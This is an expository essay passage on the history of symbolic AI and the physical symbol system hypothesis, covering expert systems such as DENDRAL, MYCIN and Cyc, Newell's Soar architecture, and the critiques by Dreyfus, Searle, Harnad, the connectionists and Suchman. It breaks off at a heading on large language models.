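In the mid-1960s, as GPS struggled with a wider range of tasks, researchers who still believed in symbol systems began designing them differently. At Stanford, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum gave programs extensive knowledge of a single subject. Newell worked on the fixed mechanisms a mind would need regardless of what it knew.

### What DENDRAL knew

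Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He thought the same was true of people. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra, and even the best human problem solvers are weak outside their own subjects.

His main evidence was DENDRAL, which he and his colleagues began in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules. A chemist may know which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they are joined. Two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form ethanol or dimethyl ether, and a large molecule can have millions of possible arrangements. To narrow them down, the chemist uses a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses.

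DENDRAL first used rules about how molecules break apart to infer that certain groups of atoms were present or absent. It then listed every structure that fitted, treating each known group as a single large atom. Finally, it predicted the fragments each candidate would produce and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the data.

This was still search, but knowledge eliminated most of the candidates. For one compound with twenty carbon atoms, the rules of mass spectrometry left more than 1.25 million candidates. When Feigenbaum's group added a simple theory for reading data from a second instrument, only the correct structure remained. A computer would have to be a million times faster to get the same benefit from speed alone. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already traced DENDRAL's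 power largely to its chemical knowledge. Because it depended on this knowledge, the program rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had supplied detailed rules.

### MYCIN and its judges

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One of its rules, slightly reworded, was:

```
IF    the sample came from the patient's blood, and
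      the organism does not hold the Gram stain, and
      the organism is rod-shaped, and
      the patient's defences are weakened
THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is
      Pseudomonas aeruginosa
```

To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules with conclusions about its identity and tried to establish that their conditions held. It checked some conditions against the patient's data, asked the doctor about others, and treated the rest as subgoals for other rules. The Logic Theorist had worked backwards from theorems in much the same way.

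The number expresses the expert's confidence in the rule. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the second removed 40 per cent of the doubt left by the first, giving MYCIN a combined strength of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Feigenbaum admitted that the scheme was ad hoc, but he cared more that experts could follow it. A doctor could also type WHY in response to a question, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply.

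*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the program's prescriptions alongside those of people at Stanford and the treatment each patient had received. The raters did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment |
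|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Best-rated of five faculty specialists | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Hospital resident | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better. It beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80. The judges also disagreed. When MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone for one infection, four judges had chosen the same treatment, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. The program worked from written case summaries, so the study did not test whether it could help in a busy ward. MYCIN never went into routine use.

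Feigenbaum's group then replaced MYCIN's infection rules with 55 rules for diagnosing lung disease. The resulting program, PUFF, agreed with its expert in about 90 to 100 per cent of 150 new cases, depending on the disease and on how close a match the researchers required. The researchers could reuse MYCIN's method because they had kept it separate from the subject matter, as in GPS, but PUFF's accuracy came from the new rules.

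### Why knowledge became the obstacle

The engineers needed less than 50 hours with the expert to build PUFF. This was not much time, but engineers had to repeat the work for every new subject. Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge "the bottleneck problem". Experts could not state much of what they knew, as Ericsson and Simon's account of practised skills would suggest, so an engineer had to draw it out by going through one case after another with them. PUFF's expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated when the rules led to a wrong diagnosis.

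A program could sometimes find the rules itself. META-DENDRAL used the spectra of known molecules to infer rules about how molecules break apart, and some of these rules were new enough for a chemistry journal to publish. But it had a precise format for its rules and a supply of solved examples, both of which most subjects lacked.

Expert systems could also become large. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, had 3,300 rules and more than 7,000 descriptions of components by about 1984. Commercial excitement exceeded what such projects could deliver, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed unrealistic expectations partly on the flamboyance of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems".

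These programs also failed abruptly on problems outside their subject. Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a program for skin diseases that, given a description of a rusty car, might diagnose measles. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project he started in Texas in 1984 to write down the common sense that other programs lacked. In one of his examples, a reader learns that Napoleon died and that the news saddened Wellington, and infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon. No encyclopaedia states the rule behind this inference, that people must be alive to be sad. Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading.

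By Lenat's death in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements. His company had sold it for uses such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records, but people still had to enter or check much of its knowledge, and it never became generally intelligent. The store was so large that Cyc's engineers had to divide it into contexts and write more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules to find relevant statements quickly enough. Bar-Hillel had raised this problem in 1958, and it took decades of engineering to address. The company published few results on standard tests, so outsiders found it hard to judge how much common sense the program had gained.

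Cyc is good evidence that people cannot supply enough everyday knowledge by typing it in, at least with the methods and money Lenat had. It does not refute Feigenbaum's claim that power comes from knowledge.

### Rules instead of programs

In 1973 Newell complained to his fellow psychologists that they were studying the mind one effect at a time. His paper, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, listed 59 phenomena they had found and two dozen either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that continuing this way would produce a theory. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, he thought the existing data could determine much of the mind's structure if a single theory had to explain all the data.

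Such a theory needs a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's tasks. Newell built his from production systems, which are collections of if-then rules that act on a short-term working memory. He and Simon had turned to these systems because of faults in GPS. Once a GPS subroutine had started on a subgoal, it kept going deeper without regard to the wider situation. People solving digit puzzles also made many choices based on some detail of the situation rather than on its difference from the goal. Newell and Simon charted these choices, wrote down the conditions for each, and found that the list was nearly a program.

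These three rules add two numbers by counting:

```
START  IF the goal is to add A and B, and there is no total
       THEN set the total to A and the count to 0
STEP   IF there is a count and it is less than B
       THEN add 1 to the total and 1 to the count
STOP   IF the count equals B
       THEN print the total and drop the goal
```

Given the goal of adding 5 and 2, they run as follows:

| Total and count | Rule that fits | Result |
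|---|---|---|
| None | START | Total 5, count 0 |
| Total 5, count 0 | STEP | Total 6, count 1 |
| Total 6, count 1 | STEP | Total 7, count 2 |
| Total 7, count 2 | STOP | Prints 7 and drops the goal |

No rule calls another. A programmer could speed up 2 + 5 by adding a rule that swaps the numbers if A is smaller and there is no total. But the START rule would also match, so the system needs a way to choose between them. PSG, one of Newell's languages for production systems, used the first matching rule in its list. The programmer then had to put the rules in the right order, which brought back some of the work the rules were supposed to remove.

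Feigenbaum and Buchanan heard Newell lecture on production systems at Stanford in 1967 and decided to store DENDRAL's knowledge as rules. They cared less about the theory of the mind behind production systems. Feigenbaum wanted each rule to hold knowledge a specialist would recognise, while Newell wanted the whole system to work as people do.

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Newell separated what a system knows from how it stores that knowledge. For example, one driver may remember a map and another a list of turns. If we know that both want to reach the station and know the way, we can predict that they will arrive, even if we don't know which method each uses. Newell's law for this level of description was that a system will take an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal.

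The law describes an ideal, and Newell accepted that real systems fall short of it. Someone who knows the rules of chess, for example, has in a sense all the information needed to play perfectly, but cannot work out the consequences. Newell saw AI as the search for symbol-processing mechanisms that come close to the ideal. This distinction between the ideal and the mechanisms also explains how he could agree with Feigenbaum about the importance of knowledge and still spend his time on architecture.

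### Soar at an impasse

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in 1982 as an architecture for general intelligence. *SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) traces it back through GPS to the Logic Theorist. Soar represents every task as search in a problem space and stores all its long-term knowledge as rules. In each cycle, all the rules that fit the current situation apply at once, adding information and preferences such as "this move is better than that one". A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to choose what to do next.

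If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. This can happen because several options tie, the preferences contradict each other, every option has been rejected, or no rule suggests a change. Soar then automatically creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. GPS created subgoals from differences between objects and from operators that did not fit, whereas Soar creates them when it cannot select its next step.

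The example is the eight puzzle, in which the solver slides numbered tiles into an empty space:

```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

1. Soar's rules propose moving the 6 down, the 7 right or the 5 left. If no rule prefers one of these, the moves tie.
2. Soar creates a subgoal to choose between them. It has no rule that evaluates a move directly, so it reaches another impasse and creates another subgoal.
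3. In that subgoal, it tries each move on an internal copy of the board. Moving the 6 down puts it in its final place and scores 1. The other two moves take a tile out of its final place and score −1.
4. Soar now prefers moving the 6. This breaks the tie, so the architecture removes the subgoals and makes the move.

Soar also learns from this through a process called chunking. When a subgoal ends, the architecture traces which facts from before the subgoal led to the result and builds a new rule from them. Here the rule is roughly that a move scores 1 if it puts a tile where the goal requires it. The rule does not include the number 6 because the evaluation never used it. The next time a move would put any tile in its place, Soar can score the move without trying it out.

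On one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 positions without learning, 15 when it learned as it went, and 10 when it then repeated the problem. After practising with a different starting position and goal, it examined 16. So chunking did more than memorise solutions, though most of the improvement came from repeating the same problem.

### How much of Soar was general?

The most ambitious demonstration was R1-Soar, which took over part of R1's job of configuring computers. These are the numbers of decisions it needed for one small order:

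| Version | Decisions |
|---|---|
| No rules to guide the search | 1,731 |
| The same, learning as it worked | 485 |
| The same order again, after learning | 7 |
| Ten guiding rules written by people, no learning | 150 |

The 485 is more impressive than the 7, because it means rules learned early in the job helped later in the same job. In a broader test on 15 orders, learning reduced the number of decisions by 14 per cent on average during the first pass. Almost all of this reduction came from rules learned within the same order, not from earlier orders, and some new rules were too general and misled the search. Repeating the same 15 orders eventually reduced the number by 84 per cent.

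Soar's other 1987 demonstrations ranged from 13 small puzzles to early versions of two more expert systems. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, water jugs, and monkey and bananas, all of which GPS had solved. Newell and colleagues conceded that Soar's success at these tasks was not entirely surprising once people had added the knowledge.

The way Soar produced weak methods, which are general search techniques that need little knowledge of the subject, is better evidence of its generality. GPS had means-ends analysis built into its core, but in Soar it could come from a single rule that preferred moves that reduced the difference from the goal. A rule that preferred higher-scoring positions produced hill climbing, in which the solver always moves to the best position within reach. A programmer could therefore get the appropriate method by adding a piece of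 knowledge instead of writing a separate program. Chunking also worked on every task without changes.

People still supplied Soar's problem spaces, as they had for GPS. Its makers acknowledged that in 1987 Soar could not take on a new task by itself, invent a new way to represent one, or interact with an outside environment. They also listed eleven hypotheses behind the design. The first was that general intelligence requires a symbolic system, which Soar could not test because it was itself symbolic.

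Later versions of Soar could act in changing environments. In a large American military exercise in 1997, one version with more than 5,000 rules flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions. People had written those rules, so the success came from Soar's architecture rather than its learning. Researchers also found that some learned rules took so long to match that learning slowed the system down, though another version learned more than 10,000 rules without its matching getting slower.

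By 2012 Laird had added to Soar separate memories for facts and for past events, and a way to learn from rewards. In doing so, he abandoned two of the 1987 hypotheses, that rules could hold all long-term knowledge and that chunking was the only general learning mechanism needed.

### Newell and Simon part ways

Newell and Simon stayed close friends until Newell died in 1992, but after *Human Problem Solving* they never worked together on anything as large. In his Harvard lectures of 1987 and the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell called for theories that explain memory, learning, language and problem solving with the same mechanisms, and he used Soar as an example. He compared the field to a high-jump competition in which each new theory must clear a rising bar to qualify.

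Simon preferred models of particular kinds of thinking. In his autobiography, which *In Pursuit of Mind* quotes, he described his programs as covering many tasks without pretending "to model the whole mind and its control structure". One was BACON, which he developed with Pat Langley and others to study scientific discovery. Given measurements, it looked for a combination that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. With simplified figures for planets' distances from the sun (D) and the time they take to orbit it (P), it works like this:

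| D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON starts with each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P. D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. BACON's rules are simple enough to check by hand, but people had chosen the two quantities and supplied clean data, which was a large part of Kepler's problem.

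Newell's approach makes it harder to explain each result with a mechanism invented for the purpose. But Soar can run almost any set of rules, so when a Soar model matches a person's behavior, the match may be due to the rules its programmer wrote and not to the architecture. Simon's models were easier to test individually, but they did not explain how a mind switches between tasks, which Newell cared about most.

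### From Soar to language models

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere set out the features that the main cognitive architectures had come to share, in a proposal now known as the Common Model of Cognition. They drew on Soar, John Anderson's ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer Sigma. The model has a working memory connected to perception, movement, and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. It selects one action about every 50 milliseconds, and longer thought is a sequence of these selections. Its symbols have numbers attached that record things like how recently the system used a fact, so the model is less purely symbolic than the 1987 version of Soar.

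Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model in 2021 with brain scans of about 200 people doing seven tasks. They assigned each of the model's components to a brain region and compared several patterns of connections between the regions. The Common Model's pattern fitted the scans best. This supports the model's division into parts but does not show that the brain stores symbols, because a network without symbols could have the same connections.

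Researchers now combine architectures such as Soar with large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues based a design for language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions, on the ideas behind Soar. The design adds a working memory, several long-term memories and a repeated decision cycle to the model.

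James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird instead used a language model to get around the knowledge bottleneck. Their Soar agent controlled a simulated robot in jobs such as tidying a kitchen. It prompted the language model for several suggestions about what to do with each object, then rejected or repaired those that did not fit the room or the robot's abilities. In results published in 2024, the agent completed 77 to 94 per cent of its tasks without human help, and all of them when a person could confirm or reject its choices.

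The same researchers also used a language model to turn a plain description of a puzzle into a problem space, which a conventional program could then search. People had written the problem spaces for GPS and the early Soar. The 2024 results were preliminary and covered familiar kinds of puzzle, which may have been in the language model's training data.

The 2025 paper *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* looked for designs from older architectures in the new language agents. Many agents already observed, decided and acted in a cycle, and split goals into subgoals. But the paper found that they often lacked an explicit way to reconsider a commitment when circumstances changed, which older architectures had provided.

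## Which objections to the hypothesis hold up?

Feigenbaum, Lenat and Newell disagreed about how to build an intelligent symbol system, but none of them doubted that it was possible. Some critics of the hypothesis objected to its sufficiency claim, arguing that a machine could manipulate symbols perfectly and still lack something that intelligence requires. Others objected to its necessity claim, arguing that people or machines can be intelligent without being symbol systems.

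### Dreyfus on what nobody can write down

RAND, where Newell and Shaw had written their programs, published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Ten years before Newell and Simon stated their hypothesis, he attacked the idea that a digital computer with the right program could do whatever intelligent people do.

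One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but other facts sometimes decide the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey just had with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, but if it ignored some kinds of fact, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought people escape this dilemma because they keep such facts at the edge of awareness, where they affect what seems important without anyone considering them one by one.

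Dreyfus found the same ability in Newell and Simon's published record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player starts with "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player noticed the undefended rook. If the player had been searching unconsciously, and that search was fast and accurate, it made no sense to switch to a slow, conscious one.

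Dreyfus also cited the student who said he should have applied rule 6 to only the left side. Newell and Simon had suggested giving GPS "a little continuous hindsight" about its past actions. Dreyfus replied that a program that rechecked every earlier step would get bogged down, so the student must have had some way of picking the step worth revisiting.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people don't know about the goldenrod either. Anyone who is not superhumanly well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else, so the racing example proves only that no machine is infallible. Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of the most obvious algorithm as evidence that no algorithm would work, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do.

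Papert was right about the dilemma. But people somehow pick a few relevant facts out of everything they know, and in 1968 nobody knew how to make a program do it. Like Bar-Hillel before him, Dreyfus had identified a real difficulty but had not shown that it was insurmountable.

### Training wheels

Dreyfus developed the argument into one about skill in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he held that common sense is largely knowing how to deal with things and people, and that nobody could turn this know-how into a store of facts and rules.

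Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart described how people acquire skills. In his account, a beginner at chess follows rules about features such as how many pieces each side has. A more experienced player sees that the king's side is weak, and a grandmaster sees at once what to do. Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by following a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Hubert Dreyfus compared this to claiming that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

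One reply is Ericsson and Simon's comparison of practice to compiling a program. A compiled program still consists of instructions, though its user can't see them. Papert had made the general point in 1968, when he observed that we see a clear blue sky with no trace of the separate retinal cells that detect it. How an expert's thinking feels is therefore weak evidence about how it works. That the expert once learned a rule is weak evidence too, so the bicycle comparison is a fair answer to Feigenbaum.

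Even if Dreyfus was right about experts, his argument from skill mostly counts against the claim that a symbol system is necessary for intelligence. People might work without rules while a symbol system achieved the same results by other means, as Deep Blue did in chess. To refute the claim that a symbol system is sufficient, Dreyfus had to show that no such system could ever acquire the background knowledge that people have. He called making that background explicit "a hopeless task", but by 1992 he acknowledged that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible.

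### Where Dreyfus put the boundary

In 1965 Dreyfus was specific about which tasks digital computers could do, so later events provide a test:

| Task | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts, noughts and crosses, simple logic | Within reach of programs | He was right |
| Reading a typed page | Within reach of programs | He was right |
| Chess and go | Require "global intuition", so programs would make little progress | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best go players in 2016 |
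| Translating natural languages | No kind of program would work | Programs translate everyday text well |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | No kind of program would work | Programs recognise faces and handwriting |

Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Within two years, Papert arranged for him to play against Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, which beat him easily. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

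That was true of the sentence, but Dreyfus had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was near. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant advance, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it was not, Papert argued, a "near" boundary could lie beyond the ability of most human players, and would be no reason to stop the research.

Dreyfus said that significant progress on the harder tasks would require "computers of an entirely different sort". He was wrong about the machines, because the programs that later did those tasks ran on digital computers. He was closer to right about the method, because the programs that now translate and recognise faces learned from examples rather than from rules written by people.

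### The Chinese room

Searle, a colleague of Dreyfus at Berkeley, made an objection that does not depend on what computers fail to do. His example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could use its stored information about restaurants to answer that he had not.

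Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the characters by shape. He does not know that the first batch is background information, the second a story and the third a list of questions, or that the characters he hands back are answers. In time the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

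His target was what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program would give any system that ran it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

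The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Simon's family and students had formed a similar system when they acted out the Logic Theorist with cards. None of them needed to understand logic for the group to carry out the program.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

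The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that memorising the rules could put two minds in one head. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle. Cole added that one program might produce answers in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language and denials in each of knowing the other. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is not evidence that nobody does.

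I find no way around this reply within the argument as stated, because its second step concerns only the person who runs the program. 

The systems reply does not prove that the system understands anything, and Searle thought it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person did not. But his intuition is about a case that nobody could experience. If one answer took a billion steps and Searle did one a second, he would need about 32 years to finish.

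Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that it would understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He also pointed out that the reply concedes that understanding requires a causal connection with the world as well as the manipulation of symbols. This concession is awkward for strong AI as he defined it, but less so for Newell and Simon, because their definition of designation already includes such connections and because Searle again looks for understanding only in the person manipulating the symbols.

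Even if Searle's Chinese room argument is right, it does not refute the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon set a standard for behaviour, not understanding. Searle denied that the room understands Chinese, but he assumed from the start that it answers as well as a native speaker. If such a room could deal with every kind of situation equally well, it would be evidence that a physical symbol system is sufficient for general intelligent action.

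Searle's Chinese room argument was directed at views people actually held. He cited Newell's 1979 statement that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, and a 1963 paper in which Newell and Simon claimed that computers have the same kind of cognition as people. Those claims go beyond the 1976 hypothesis. Someone who accepts the argument has to reject them, but can still believe that a symbol system could do anything a person can do.

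### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad, a psychologist, thought Searle had exposed a problem that researchers could work on. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. He argued that a system made only of symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who use it.

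He proposed to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system could learn to pick out horses and stripes from what its sensors detect, perhaps with a neural network, and attach a name to each. It could then learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw.

Newell and Simon's definition of designation partly answers the objection. If a robot's symbol for a zebra appears when its camera detects one, and makes the robot turn towards the animal, the symbol gives the robot access to the zebra in their sense. A printed dictionary has no such access to anything. An editor's note in a later reprint of their lecture limits the definition to relationships inside a computer, but the lecture places the system in "a world of objects wider than just these symbolic expressions themselves".

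Newell and Simon's definition of designation only partly answers the symbol grounding objection. It specifies the connection a symbol needs to the thing it stands for, but doesn't explain how a system gets that connection. List processing, their working model of designation, connects symbols only to other symbols.

Harnad's objection justifies amending the sufficiency claim. A computer without sensors or motors could not act appropriately in a kitchen, no matter how much memory it had or how well it was organised. Newell and Simon could easily accept this amendment, since any system that acts in the world needs inputs and outputs. It is harder to tell whether the processes connecting symbols to the world must be non-symbolic, as Harnad thought. Brooks went much further and built robots that relied almost entirely on non-symbolic processes.

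### A past tense without a rule

Newell and Simon counted the lack of a specific rival theory as evidence in their favour. Dreyfus quoted that passage in 1992 and admitted that he had once had no good answer to it. Before connectionism gave him a better one, he and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of situations, paired with suitable responses, but nobody had found anything like that there.

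Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted the symbolic school, which took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, with the connectionist school, which took learning as its model and used statistics. A connectionist network consists of simple units, each with a level of activity, and stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them.

A very small network can learn when to add "-ed" to a verb. It has one input unit that is active for every verb, one input unit for each particular verb, and one output unit. The output unit adds "-ed" if the strengths of the active connections total more than 0. All strengths start at 0. If the network wrongly leaves out "-ed", the strength of each active connection goes up by 1, and if it wrongly adds "-ed", each strength goes down by 1.

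| Verb | Total ("every verb" + this verb) | Result | Strengths after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 + 0 = 0 | No "-ed", wrong | Every verb 1, walk 1 |
| go | 1 + 0 = 1 | "goed", wrong | Every verb 0, go −1 |
| look | 0 + 0 = 0 | No "-ed", wrong | Every verb 1, look 1 |
| go | 1 − 1 = 0 | No "-ed", right | No change |
| walk | 1 + 1 = 2 | "walked", right | No change |
| play (new) | 1 + 0 = 1 | "played", right | No change |

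The network makes the same mistake with "go" that children make, corrects it, and then handles a verb that was not in its training. One could call the "every verb" connection a rule in numerical form. But the network can't examine that connection, copy it or build it into another rule, the way a Lisp program can with a stored expression.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a much larger version in 1986. Its 460 input units and 460 output units represented features of the sounds in a verb, and 211,600 connections linked them. They trained the network on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 more, mostly regular. The network first got the common irregular verbs right, then began to produce errors such as "comed", and gradually recovered. Children go through a similar sequence, and psychologists had taken such errors as evidence that a child has learned a rule.

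Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors appeared because the experimenters had suddenly added many regular verbs to the network's training, whereas children's experience changes more gradually. The network also did badly on many new verbs, and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". It received only the sound of a verb, so it could not learn that "ring" becomes "rang" while "wring" becomes "wrung".

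These are serious faults in a theory of how children learn English. The past-tense network still shows that a system can behave as a rule predicts, and even overextend the rule, without storing it as an expression. Evidence for necessity was often a match between a person's behaviour and a program's rules, and the network makes such matches less convincing.

### John loves Mary

Paul Smolensky stated the connectionist position most carefully in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He proposed that a concept is usually a pattern of activity across many units, none of which stands for the concept by itself. In his view, symbolic rules approximate the network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws approximate the quantum behaviour of large objects. He accepted that people sometimes follow explicit rules, especially as beginners, but thought that intuition and practised skill work differently.

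Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism the same year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. With a slightly simplified example, their argument runs:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A symbol system can explain this, because both thoughts are arrangements of the same symbols, and its processes respond to how the symbols are arranged.
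3. If a network has one unit for each thought, it could have either thought without the other, so it leaves the fact unexplained.
4. If the network's states do have reusable parts, and its processes respond to their arrangement, the network is a symbol system built out of units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism either fails to explain thought or describes only the hardware that symbols run on. The second possibility would be consistent with the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon never required a symbol system to be made of any particular material.

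Smolensky tried to find a way between the two. In his scheme, people and roles are both patterns of numbers. Let John be (2, 1), Mary (1, 2), the one who loves (1, 1) and the one who is loved (1, −1). To put John in a role, the network multiplies each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers. It then adds the results for the two people:

| Thought | The one who loves | The one who is loved | Activity of the four units |
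|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 | 3, 1, 3, −1 |
| Mary loves John | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 3, −1, 3, 1 |

To find out who loves whom, the network can add the first two numbers, add the last two, and halve both totals. This gives (2, 1), which is John, for the first thought and (1, 2), which is Mary, for the second. The same four units can hold either thought, and no unit stands for John.

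In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's pattern cannot cause anything because it is not actually present in the four units, whereas a written expression contains its parts. They also argued that a network does not have to use this scheme. But a programmer does not have to write a symbol system that accepts both thoughts, either. Each side had shown how a system could combine ideas freely, but neither had explained why minds always do.

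Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a theory of thought has to explain such combinations, and the simplest networks could not. But they did not show that only a symbol system can explain them. The connectionists did not refute the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system either, because no network of the time came close to general intelligence. The question stayed open until researchers had far larger networks to examine.

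Connectionism never threatened the sufficiency claim. Dreyfus wrote that computers simulating connectionist networks "do not count as physical symbol systems". But the computer is a physical symbol system even if the simulated network is not, because it stores and carries out the program that simulates the network.

### Plans and photocopiers

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, objected to the idea that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. For her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she recorded pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help program. The program treated their actions as steps in a plan, but it could detect only a few things, such as which buttons they pressed, and not their discussions of what to do. If it repeated an instruction because there was another page to copy, they could think they had made a mistake.

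Suchman's best-known example is a canoeist about to go down some rapids. The canoeist may plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water has to respond to the current from moment to moment. Suchman argues that the plan helps the canoeist get into a good position to use the skills needed to do this, but does not determine each stroke.

Vera and Simon interpreted the situated action movement as claiming that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They replied that a plan can be a strategy for choosing each action based on what the system currently detects, rather than a fixed list of actions. Shakey's door routine had already worked this way.

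This is a good defence of symbolic models, although Vera and Simon's broad definition of a symbol weakens it. It is less effective against Suchman, who had not called plans irrelevant. Her recordings are good evidence against designing a machine on the assumption that its users follow a plan it can infer from a few button presses. The physical symbol system hypothesis doesn't depend on that assumption, so her findings don't refute either half of it.

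### What survives

| Objection | Target | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write down common sense as facts and rules (Dreyfus) | Sufficiency | Attempts to write it all by hand have failed, but so have the limits he set for digital computers |
| Experts act without following rules (Dreyfus) | Necessity | A possibility that experts' own impressions cannot settle |
| Running a program is not enough for understanding (Searle) | Strong AI | A dispute about understanding, which the hypothesis does not mention |
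| Symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own (Harnad) | Sufficiency | The system also needs suitable connections to the world |
| Networks can behave as if they followed rules (Rumelhart and McClelland, Smolensky) | Necessity | Rule-like behaviour is weak evidence of stored rules, but a rival theory must explain how thoughts combine |
| People do not simply carry out plans (Suchman) | Action as the execution of a plan | Plans guide action without fixing each step, which a symbol system can allow for |

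## Do large language models refute the hypothesis or satisfy it?

Developers train a large language model to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. Nobody writes operators, ranks differences or fills in a table of connections for it. Its success counts against the view that people have to design an intelligent program by hand, but Newell and Simon's hypothesis does not require hand design.

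### The bitter lesson

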